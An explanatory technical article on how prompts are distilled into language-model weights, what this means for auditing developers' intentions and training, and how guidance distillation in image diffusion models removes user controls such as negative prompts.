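# Training prompted behaviour into a model's weights, and what can still be audited

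## What does it mean to train a prompt into a model's weights?

Context distillation, also called prompt distillation, trains a language model to behave as though it had been given a certain prompt when it hasn't. A developer writes an instruction that produces the behaviour, then uses the instructed model's answers to train a version that gives the same answers without the instruction. This stores the instruction's effect in the model's weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Prompt Distillation*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the example of an instruction to label the language of a text. After training, the model returns "ja" when given a line of Japanese, with no instruction in its input.

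### Prompting and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate a reply, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text X, written P(X), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

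Anything placed in front of X changes these numbers. With a context C in front, the model computes P(X | C), the probability of X given C, but its weights don't change. A system prompt is a context that comes before the user's message and tells the model how to behave. It affects the model only while it is present, so in a new conversation without C, the model computes P(X) again. Ye, Dong and colleagues call knowledge held this way transient in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026).

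Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on chosen examples. It alters the weights themselves, and so it can alter the model's behaviour in every later conversation, whatever text comes first. Context distillation uses fine-tuning to make a prompt's effect permanent. If Q stands for the model after training, the aim is

Q(X) ≈ P(X | C).

The model on the right is the teacher, which has the source prompt C, and the model on the left is the student, which does not.

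An online shop might run its customer chat on a general-purpose model with the system prompt "answer in French and never promise refunds after 30 days". A customer writes in English that she bought boots six weeks ago and asks for a refund. Without the prompt, the model might give "Sure" a 40% chance of being the first word of its reply and "Désolé" well under 1%. With the prompt, "Désolé" might rise to 60% and "Sure" fall to nearly zero. These figures are invented, but a prompt does nothing more than shift the probabilities in this way at every token.

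To distil the prompt, the developer collects customer questions, runs the prompted model on them, and trains a copy of the model to produce the same answers from the questions alone. The shop can then delete its system prompt. If the training works, the next customer with six-week-old boots gets a polite refusal in French, even though nothing in the model's input mentions French or 30 days. But the training included only the prompted model's answers, not the rule itself, so how the copy handles a 31-day-old purchase depends on how well those answers conveyed the cutoff.

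The formula constrains only what the student does without C, so it doesn't guarantee that restoring C is harmless. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints in 14 combinations of model and task, then put the original text back. In 8 of the 14, accuracy fell, and the student often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text.

### The 2021 origin

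The technique comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a simple baseline for making a model helpful, honest and harmless. Their models, the largest with 52 billion weights, had learned to continue text but had not been trained as assistants. Two of the researchers therefore wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed, and none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

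The prompt worked well for something so improvised. Askell and colleagues had written about 200 test items, each a query with a better and a worse response, and the prompt made the models better at picking the better one. It helped even on the harmlessness items, although the conversations in it didn't demonstrate harmlessness. But the prompt took up most of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once, and the computer had to process it again each time. Fine-tuning on such a small text risked damaging the models' other abilities. The team instead trained the models to reproduce the prompted model's probabilities, and named this context distillation.

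The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, though not all. The toxicity test used 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and an automatic detector scored them. After the harmless openings, prompting and distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts. After the toxic ones, the reduction grew with model size, and the two methods performed similarly from about 12 billion weights upwards. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Both methods slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

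Automatic tests mostly found no difference between the prompted model and its distilled counterpart, but people noticed one. Paid contractors chatted with pairs of models, chose the more helpful and honest reply, and preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues called this weak evidence of some degradation. The small gap may be less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison could miss large differences. The same contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-weight model from the 52-billion one, which the researchers attributed to the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. Cutting the prompt from 14 conversations to one reduced the contractors' preference for the model about as much as distilling the prompt did.

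These models are long obsolete. Developers now start from models that already work as assistants, and they distil narrower prompts. Ye and colleagues, for instance, distil prompts for answering medical questions and classifying harmful content.

### What context distillation is not

Distillation classically means training a small model to imitate a large one. Both models are given the same input, and the student learns from the difference between their weights. In context distillation, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context*, the two models start with identical weights but are given different inputs. In one of their experiments, the teacher was given a task description with worked examples, while the student was given only the task input. The student's score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 before training to 34.7 after it, compared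 with 43.4 for the teacher. Because both started as the same model, the gain can only have come from the extra text given to the teacher.

In practice, training in a prompt is not always separate from transferring a larger model's abilities. Ye and colleagues allow the teacher to be larger than the student, and in the 2021 work the prompted 52-billion-weight model supplied the training targets for students of every size. A student trained by a larger model takes on some of that model's abilities along with the effect of the prompt, so the prompt alone can't fully explain how the student's behaviour changed.

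Training a model on the text of the prompt is a different procedure, with a different result. Askell and colleagues illustrated this with counting. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 as a prompt assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, so it becomes very good at continuing a count that is under way, but it does not open with 64 as if it had just read the list. By the same logic, fine-tuning the shop's model on the sentence about French and refunds would make it more likely to write that sentence, which would do little to help a customer. The difference is smaller when the prompt consists of example conversations, because imitating them is then much the same as following them. In the 2021 tests, distillation beat fine-tuning on the prompt, but most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers put a short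 prompt in front of both models.

A developer who only wants a shorter prompt can compress it. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained a model to compress an instruction into the internal values it computes at one or a few special tokens, which then replace the full text. They compressed prompts by up to 26 times with little loss of quality. The model is trained once to compress many instructions, so a shop that changed its limit from 30 days to 14 would just compress the new sentence, whereas a distilled model would have to be trained again. The compressed instruction also stays outside the weights, so the operator can swap or remove it, although a person can no longer read it.

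### Three questions for an auditor

Among the advantages of prompting, Askell and colleagues counted the fact that people can easily interpret a prompt. Distillation gives that up, and the loss falls on whoever has to check the model. An audit, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it, is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. For behaviour that comes from training, auditability is a matter of how far such a party can answer three questions:

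- What did the developer intend?
- What did the training put into the weights?
- What does the model do now?

The answers can differ. The shop's manager may have intended a 30-day limit while somebody typed 60 into the source prompt. The source prompt may have been right, but the collected questions included no purchase older than a month, so the training hardly covered the refund rule. Or the model may have learned the rule as planned and then lost it in a later round of training. While the prompt is still in use, reading one line of it largely settles what the shop wanted and what it told the model, but after distillation each answer needs its own evidence.

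Developers are best placed to supply it because they hold the source prompt, the training data, the weights and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), if they kept them. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), professional norms give a company's internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need, but every extra person with access to weights or training pipelines adds a security risk.

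Customers see far less, because they can only question the model and read what its developer publishes. Developers differ in how much they publish. In March 2026, xAI was publishing the system prompts of its Grok assistants and Anthropic those of its web and phone apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had provided none, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026). Even the US government accepts limits. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, reported by GovExec (2025), requires federal agencies to get enough information from a vendor to judge whether a model meets the government's "Unbiased AI Principles", but says they should avoid compelling the vendor to hand over weights. The guidance also acknowledges that vendors further from the original developer will generally have less information to give, so a shop that buys its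 assistant from a reseller may never learn that anyone distilled a prompt into it.

At the start of 2026, outside evaluators usually had what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access. They could query the model and observe its outputs but not its internals, so they could test what the model does now but learn little about how it came to do it. White-box access, at the other extreme, includes the weights and the training data. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, training documentation and checkpoint histories among the things a company might show an auditor. Access alone does not solve what they call the "completeness problem" of confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant training run, including any distillation runs.

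Outside evaluators have also often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). This began to change in autumn 2026, when Anthropic started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic did not think it could publish everything, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information as commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, a team of six who will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use under scoped rules of access. The team is looking for models that subvert oversight, so a distilled prompt would interest them only if it bore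 on that. The programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI also commit to describing how they intend their most capable models to behave. The description must cover the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, notes that a specification (a written statement of intended behaviour) differs from a system prompt because it need never be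 part of the model's input.

The code defines a system prompt as material that a model receives before a user interaction begins. This most naturally means text given to the deployed model, so a source prompt that only the teacher read, months earlier, would not count. If the content of that source prompt matters to the serious risks the code covers, it should then appear among the stated principles. Where the EU's AI Office suspects that a developer has left something out, Chan suggests asking directly and looking at indirect evidence, including the developer's account of how it generated and filtered its training data.

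## How is a prompt distilled into a language model, step by step?

In the simplest procedure, the developer chooses a set of queries, has the prompted model answer them, removes the source prompt, and trains a copy of the model, called the student, on the query-answer pairs. The online shop would end up with a file of English questions and French answers, with no record of why the answers are in French. It is worth asking how a developer generated and filtered these data, because in ordinary context distillation only they carry the source prompt's effect into the student.

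A developer can train the student on the teacher's answers in two ways. One is to make each token the teacher wrote more probable. The other is to record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token at each position, and train the student to match those probabilities. Snell and colleagues match the probabilities, because training on the written tokens alone wastes information and makes the learning signal noisy. A vocabulary often has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so storing all the probabilities at every position takes a lot of memory. Snell and colleagues approximated each distribution by sampling 100 tokens from it, and Askell and colleagues kept the 50 most probable tokens and grouped the rest into a 51st category.

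In that 2021 work, the team put the prompt in front of existing text, half of it general training text and half questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They labelled the Stack Exchange answers as an assistant's to keep the material close to conversation. They then ran the largest model, the teacher, over the text once and stored its predictions at each position. The students learned to match the prompted teacher's predictions on other people's writing, rather than learning from answers the teacher had written. Later methods mostly use text written by the teacher or the student.

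### Why the prompt's own text won't do

Training on the prompt itself, though simpler because it needs no queries, gives a different result from context distillation, as the 2021 counting example shows. Fine-tuning on the list from 1 to 63 raises P(C), the probability of the list itself, so the model learns to start with 1. Context distillation instead trains the student to match P(X | C), the probability of text X given the list, so the student learns to give 64 a high probability even without the list. Askell and colleagues kept fine-tuning on the list until their models were very confident at counting, but the models never learned to begin with 64.

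Snell and colleagues compared distillation with direct training on the task of turning English questions into database queries. With four worked examples in its prompt, their model got 27.7% of the queries right. Training directly on those examples gave 13.4%, and distilling them gave 22.1%. With eight examples, distillation nearly matched the prompt, at 27.9% against 28.2%, while direct training reached 18.9%. Some of distillation's advantage over direct training probably comes from extra data, since the distilled model also trained on new questions generated by the teacher.

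### The loss function

Training needs a number that says how far the student is from the teacher. Context distillation uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If P stands for the prompted model's probabilities for the next token and Q for the student's, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. This is the forward KL, the loss that Askell and colleagues used.

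Suppose there are only two possible openings. The prompted model gives "Bonjour" 0.9 and "Hello" 0.1, and the model without the prompt gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss before any training is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208,

or about 1.15 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a whole answer, the developer adds up or averages the losses at each token.

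A model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The quickest way to lower the forward KL is to change each score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Here that means raising the score of "Bonjour" by 0.7 and lowering that of "Hello" by 0.7. If a training step did exactly that, the student's probability of "Bonjour" would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5, and the loss would fall to 0.36. Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that the model also uses for other prompts, so training it to greet the boots customer in French can change how it answers people who have nothing to do with the shop.

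Swapping the two models in the formula gives the reverse KL:

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664,

or about 1.36 nats. The two directions are close in this example, but they can rank students in opposite orders. Suppose the teacher uses "Bonjour" and "Salut" equally often and almost never says "Hello":

| | Bonjour | Salut | Hello | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
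| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that settles on one greeting | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that uses all three equally | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that greets a third of the customers in English, while reverse KL is lower for the one that has almost stopped saying "Salut". Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely says something the teacher often says. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student says something the teacher avoids. *E²-OPSD* (2026) explains that each can grow without limit in its respective case. Reverse KL looks like the safer choice for a prohibition like "never promise refunds", because it penalises a student that promises them.

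Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, but these are only tendencies. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that qualify this distinction when training has a finite budget. It also reports a comparison on mathematics problems in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average, though the answers became far longer in one setting.

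### Templates, selectors and overwriting

Snell and colleagues turned the 2021 procedure into a more general one. Besides a source of queries x, the developer supplies three things. A teacher template adds the full instructions to each query. A student template adds less, perhaps only a label or nothing at all. An output selector f then decides which part of the teacher's answer y the student has to reproduce. Training minimises the average of

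−log P_student( f(y) | student template applied to x ),

with y sampled from the teacher. The 2021 method is the special case in which the student template adds nothing and the selector keeps everything.

A developer can use the selector to distil a model's working as well as its instructions. Snell and colleagues used 500 examples to teach a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out its working, and it got 93% of the sums right. They then had it solve many more sums, used the selector to remove the working, and trained a student on the questions and final answers. The student's accuracy at answering directly rose from 0% to 95%. Anyone who later read the training file would see the questions and answers but not the working used to produce them.

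Because the loss is a sum over queries, a developer can distil several prompts at once by adding their losses. They can also distil prompts in sequence, starting each round from the weights the previous one produced, so that new instructions overwrite old ones. Snell and colleagues tested this overwriting by teaching a model to link four classification tasks to four index numbers, so that a number in the student's input replaced the full instructions. They then shuffled which number went with which task and distilled again.

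The result depended on which texts appeared with each number in training. For one student, each number appeared only with texts from its own task. For the other, every number appeared with texts from all four tasks. Given the right new number, the students had similar accuracy, 68% and 70%. Given the wrong number, a student that relied on the numbers should do badly at the task the text came from. The student trained on mixed texts scored 16% on that task, but the other still scored 61%. It had learned to recognise each task from the kind of text and largely ignored the number, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

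The shop could run into the same problem. If it cuts its refund limit from 30 days to 14 and distils the new prompt into the old student, the two rules give different answers only for purchases between 14 and 30 days old. Training on queries that include no such purchases would do little to remove the old limit from the student.

### Training on the student's own answers

When the training text comes from the teacher or from a corpus, the student trains on text it didn't write, but once deployed it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, if the student opens with "Sure", which the prompted teacher almost never does, it may have had no training examples of how to recover from there.

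On-policy context distillation, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2026, has the student write the answers and uses the teacher only to score them. With c for the source prompt, the algorithm is:

```
for each batch of queries x:
    y = answer written by the student, given x only
    for each position t in y:
        q = student's next-token probabilities, given x and y up to t
        p = teacher's next-token probabilities, given c, x and y up to t
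        D[t] = sum of q(v) * (ln q(v) - ln p(v))
               over the student's 256 likeliest tokens v
    loss = average of D[t] over the answer
    change the student's weights slightly to lower the loss
```

The quantity D[t] is the reverse KL, cut off after 256 tokens. If the student writes "Sure, we can refund", the teacher processes the same words with the source prompt in front and gives "Sure" a very low probability. The loss at that position is high, and the update makes "Sure" less likely. At the next position, the teacher gives its probabilities for what follows "Sure", so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. In most of Ye and colleagues' tests, this worked better than training on text written by the teacher.

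On-policy training usually uses reverse KL, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the source of the training text and the direction of the KL are separate choices. The usual pairing is convenient because reverse KL is an average over tokens sampled from the student, which on-policy training already generates.

Who writes the training text also affects what an auditor can examine later. Off-policy training uses a file of answers, which the developer can keep and hand over. In on-policy training, the current version of the student writes each answer, which is lost unless the developer logs it. Ye and colleagues trained for 50 steps on batches of 128, or about 6,400 answers. Regenerating those answers later would require the queries, the intermediate checkpoints and the random seeds.

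The teacher can be a larger model, a frozen copy of the student from before training, or the student itself, which Ye and colleagues call self-distillation. In their version, the same model writes without the source prompt in its input and scores with it. This avoids keeping a second model, but every update also changes the target. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, self-distillation reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher. On medical questions, it reached 50.0%, compared with 56.8%. Some runs eventually diverged, although a slowly moving average of the student's weights makes a steadier teacher. Other researchers use "self-distillation" whenever the teacher and student start as the same model, whether or not the teacher is frozen, so the term alone in a developer's report doesn't identify which weights supplied the target.

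To stop the student from getting worse when the source prompt comes back, Wang and colleagues add a second term to the on-policy loss:

β × KL( student without c ‖ student with c ).

The setting β controls how much this term counts. During each update, the method holds the student's answer without the prompt fixed, so only its behaviour with the prompt changes. In the worst of the medical tests, restoring the prompt had turned 15.7% of the student's correct answers into wrong ones, and the extra term cut this to 1.6%. The more obvious remedy, training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, worked less well. In a trial of that remedy on one model, accuracy with the prompt collapsed early, then gradually recovered.

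Developers can also remove the text gradually. *SkillCore* (2026) describes SKILLO, a method that uses reinforcement learning as it withdraws the written description of a skill.

### Computing the weight change directly

Each of these methods needs a training run for every new prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a weight change from the prompt's effect on the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. A typical language model consists of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which multiplies the result by matrices of weights. A prompt can affect later tokens only through attention. Some of the same researchers had already proved that a change to the feed-forward weights can reproduce this effect exactly, but the change is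 different for every token. The 2025 method looks for one fixed change that reproduces the effect as closely as possible across all tokens.

It runs the model twice on the same queries and answers, with the instruction and without it. Call the attention output for token i without the instruction aᵢ, and the difference that the instruction makes δᵢ. The average of the δᵢ gives a "thought vector", which the method adds as a constant. For a weight matrix W, it also finds the "thought matrix" M that minimises

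Σ ‖ M aᵢ − W δᵢ ‖².

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to points, and the solution is

M = ( Σ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ ) ( Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ )⁻¹.

As an example with single numbers instead of vectors, let W = 3, let two tokens have a = 1 and a = 2, and let the instruction add δ = 0.5 to both. The ideal correction for each token is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The formula gives M = (1.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.9, so the actual corrections are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No single M gives the ideal correction for both tokens, and fitting M in a large model involves the same kind of compromise in thousands of dimensions. The method adds a fraction of M to W and repeats the calculation for each layer.

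Mazzawi and colleagues tried this on a small Google model with a billion weights. Ten examples were enough to replace the instruction "Sum the numbers:" or "Multiply the numbers:" with no loss of accuracy on three single-digit numbers. An instruction to rewrite toxic sentences also transferred well. Toxicity fell from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% when the instruction was in the prompt. The model did worse at naming a country's capital, with 47.6% accuracy compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt.

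The method is also sensitive to wording. The researchers stored an invented dictionary of 32 entries in the weights. The model got 91% of lookups right when the questions were phrased as they had been during the calculation, but only 42.7% with other phrasings. An auditor who happened to use the developer's phrasing would greatly overestimate the patch's reliability.

### A network that outputs the adapter

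*Doc-to-LoRA* replaces the separate training runs with one large run in advance. LoRA is a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of the matrices:

W′ = W + α B A.

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and α sets the correction's strength. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only 32,000. The set of corrections for a whole model is called an adapter, which a developer can store as a separate file and attach or remove.

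Normally a developer trains an adapter for each task. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the activations that a text produces in the target model and returns A and B for every layer in one pass. To train it, the team at Sakana AI gathered about 3.2 million texts and had a model write questions about them, ten for most texts. The target model answered each question with the text in its context, and the team recorded its probabilities. The loss is again forward KL, with the model that reads the text as teacher and the same model plus the generated adapter as student. Training updates the hypernetwork rather than the adapter directly, so the hypernetwork learns to produce adapters for texts it has never processed.

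Turning a new text into an adapter then takes less than a second, compared with over 100 seconds for ordinary distillation with generated questions on the same reading-comprehension test. Other groups now pursue the idea. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), for example, replaces the separate optimisation for each text with one learned mapping.

These networks mostly learn facts from documents, and it isn't clear that they can handle instructions about behaviour. Charakorn and colleagues name safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for distillation. But when they gave their network the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked unrelated factual questions, the model's score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Ordinary distillation of the same sentence gave a score of 0.211. The researchers suspect that the network learned to treat every question as being about the text it had just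 processed, because that was always the case in training.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that adapters generated this way concentrate their changes in fewer directions than directly trained ones and resemble each other much more from one document to the next. An auditor who compares an unknown adapter with known examples should therefore find out which route produced it. However, anyone with the text and the hypernetwork can check a generated adapter by generating it again and comparing the two. According to *vSFT* (2026), developers can also store and edit such adapters as plain text and turn them into weights only when needed.

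### The choices an auditor needs on record

Repeating a distillation requires every setting, including the learning rate. An auditor who wants to know what the model learned from it needs only the exact source prompt, the starting weights, the teacher, and a record of four choices.

The query set matters most, because it determines where the student has practised the behaviour. Some developers write queries to suit the prompt, but *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used one general set of reading-comprehension questions to distil a variety of instructions. The auditor also needs the queries to judge the developer's tests. Charakorn and colleagues tested ordinary distillation on 100 reading passages, scoring students relative to a model that could see the passage. Students trained on the test question itself scored 0.988, while those trained on 100 other questions about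 the passage scored 0.650. A developer whose test questions overlap with its training queries could therefore report a misleadingly high score without intending to. If the queries contain customers' private messages, the auditor could reasonably accept the program that selected them and a cleaned sample instead.

Developers can then filter the prompted model's answers. Bhargava and colleagues keep them all, but a shop might well discard those its manager finds too blunt. The student then learns the manager's taste along with the prompt, which doesn't mention bluntness. A filter is in effect a second set of instructions, so the auditor needs its rule and preferably the rejected answers. Developers may filter prompts as well. In some experiments, Ye and colleagues had a model write 300 collections of lessons from problems it had worked on, scored each collection by how much it helped on new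 problems, and distilled the best one. No person wrote that source prompt, so the scoring test is better evidence of what the developers wanted than the prompt's text.

A developer must also decide whether to train an adapter or all the weights. Bhargava and colleagues trained adapters, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights. An auditor can isolate the effect of this round of training by running the model with and without the adapter. If the developer trained all the weights or merged the adapter into the model, the same comparison requires the weights from just before distillation, so the record should include that checkpoint.

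Finally, the developer decides when to stop training. Prompt Baking uses the stopping point to control the strength of the prompt's effect, since stopping early gives a "half-baked" model in which the effect is weaker. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every two steps and picked the one with the highest test accuracy, which slightly inflates the accuracy they report. In one of Wang and colleagues' game experiments, restoring the source prompt overturned about 70% of the student's wins after 20 to 30 training steps, but only 5.6% by the end of the 100 steps. Two models from the same run, with the same prompt and queries, could therefore behave quite differently, so the auditor needs to know which test the developer used to choose between them.

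## What is guidance distillation, and what control does it remove?

Guidance distillation, a term used mainly in image generation, trains a model to produce in one pass a result that normally takes two, one with the user's prompt and one without it. As in context distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher that uses more input or computation. Here, though, the student still receives the user's prompt. It skips only the pass without the prompt, which removes some of the user's ways of steering the image.

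### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. To train one, a developer takes a captioned picture x, mixes it with random noise ε, and trains the model to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the mixture as

z = αx + σε,

where α and σ set the amounts of picture and noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. A model that can predict the noise can also estimate the picture, as (z − σ × predicted noise) / α. Take a single pixel with brightness 0.5, noise of 1, α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The mixture is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and a correct prediction of 1 gives back (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

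To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise. The model's first estimate is poor because there is no picture to recover, so the program removes only part of the predicted noise and runs the model again on the result. It often repeats this about 50 times.

### Guidance and negative prompts

Followed literally, this procedure often gives low-quality images that fit the prompt badly, as Perez Jensen and Sadat (2025) note in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*. Ho and Salimans' remedy, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice at every step. One run has the prompt (conditional) and the other has an empty caption (unconditional). The program then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

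output = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional).

Suppose the model predicts noise of 0.2 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a guidance strength of w = 4, the output is 0.2 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.4. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction of 0.5, and setting it to 0 ignores the prompt. Papers define w differently, and Ho and Salimans' w is one lower than the w used here and below. Some newer generators predict a "velocity", roughly the direction from noise to picture, instead of the noise. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) applies the same formula to velocities.

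A single network can make both predictions because the developer randomly replaces some captions with an empty one during training. The method is called "classifier-free" because an earlier form of guidance needed a separate image classifier trained on noisy pictures.

In terms of probabilities, the formula favours images in proportion to

P(image | prompt) × P(prompt | image)^(w − 1).

A high w therefore favours images from which someone could easily guess the prompt. Ho and Salimans caution that this holds only for exact predictions, and a trained network's predictions are approximate. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), strengthening guidance beyond the ordinary prompted prediction brings images closer to the prompt but makes them less diverse. If the online shop wanted pictures of brown leather boots, a high w would produce images that clearly match that description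 but show much the same pair each time.

The second pass also allows negative prompts. The user replaces the empty caption with a description of something to avoid, and each step then moves away from that description. If the shop enters "people" and the model then predicts 0.3 for the pixel, the output becomes 0.3 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.1 instead of 1.4.

### Training one pass to do the work of two

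Running the model twice doubles the computation in every step. In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) trained a student to produce the combined result in one run. The student receives the noisy image, the prompt and w, and the loss is the squared difference between its output and the teacher's guided output. For the pixel above, the student has to output 1.4 when w is 4. (The language-model methods use KL divergence because their outputs are probabilities.) The student starts with the teacher's weights, plus new weights for reading w, and each training example uses a value of w drawn randomly from a chosen range. A single student trained this way did about as well as students each trained for one value of w.

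In a second stage, Meng and colleagues reduced the number of steps. They trained a student to do in one step what its teacher did in two, then made that student the next teacher and repeated. They report a speedup of up to 256 times on 64-by-64-pixel images, but dropping the second pass accounts for only a factor of two.

One measure of quality was FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, for which lower is better. At w = 1.3, a student using 8 steps scored 2.05, and a teacher using 1,024 steps scored 2.36. At w = 5, the student scored 26.62 and the teacher 23.94. The student was therefore a worse substitute at the stronger setting, though these figures combine the effects of both stages.

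Perez Jensen and Sadat's method, adapter guidance distillation, keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable layers beside the model's attention layers. These adapters receive w along with the prompt and correct the model's output. For a Diffusion Transformer (DiT) with 676 million weights, the adapters added 16 million, about 2%. Training them took 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with 160 minutes for retraining the whole model by the earlier method.

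Perez Jensen and Sadat also changed the training data. They ran the two-pass model, saved its intermediate images and guided predictions, and trained the adapters on those. Meng and colleagues had used real pictures with added noise, which differ from the intermediate images that a model produces under guidance. This mismatch is much like exposure bias in language models. The new training data alone improved FID on DiT from 5.54 to 5.03. For the text-to-image models, Perez Jensen and Sadat needed only 500 captions.

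In their results below, precision measures the quality of individual images and recall measures diversity. For both, higher is better.

| Model | Method | Steps per second | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Two passes | 8.83 | 5.30 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| DiT | Adapter | 15.50 | 5.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Two passes | 0.91 | 20.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Adapter | 1.79 | 21.09 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
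| Stable Diffusion XL | Two passes | 0.33 | 22.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Adapter | 0.64 | 22.98 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Speed nearly doubles and FID hardly changes. The DiT result is less clearly an improvement than it looks from FID alone, because precision fell while recall rose. Lowering w slightly would have a similar effect, so the adapter may be applying somewhat weaker guidance than it is set to.

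### Which controls survive

A negative prompt replaces the empty caption in the second pass, which the student doesn't run. In principle, a developer could train the student on many negative prompts, supplied as an extra input. But Perez Jensen and Sadat, like Meng and colleagues, trained their students only to reproduce the comparison with an empty caption.

The user can still set the guidance strength, w, if the developer keeps it as an input to the distilled model. Otherwise the user gets whatever strength the developer chose for training. For example, one of the student models in *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* has no input for w. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes distilling the model at w = 1 and applying guidance afterwards, at any strength, so the developer doesn't have to choose one in advance.

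Keeping guidance strength as an input doesn't guarantee that every value works. Perez Jensen and Sadat used Meng and colleagues' method to train a student on strengths from 1 to 6, and the student failed completely when they set the strength, w, to 10. Perez Jensen and Sadat's own adapters still produced meaningful images at that setting. Removing the adapters also restores the original two-pass model and its controls.

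The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, a widely used image generator with 12 billion weights, lists guidance distillation among the model's features, and its sample code sets the guidance scale to 3.5. The user can therefore still choose a strength, but the number is now an input to the network rather than a multiplier in a formula.

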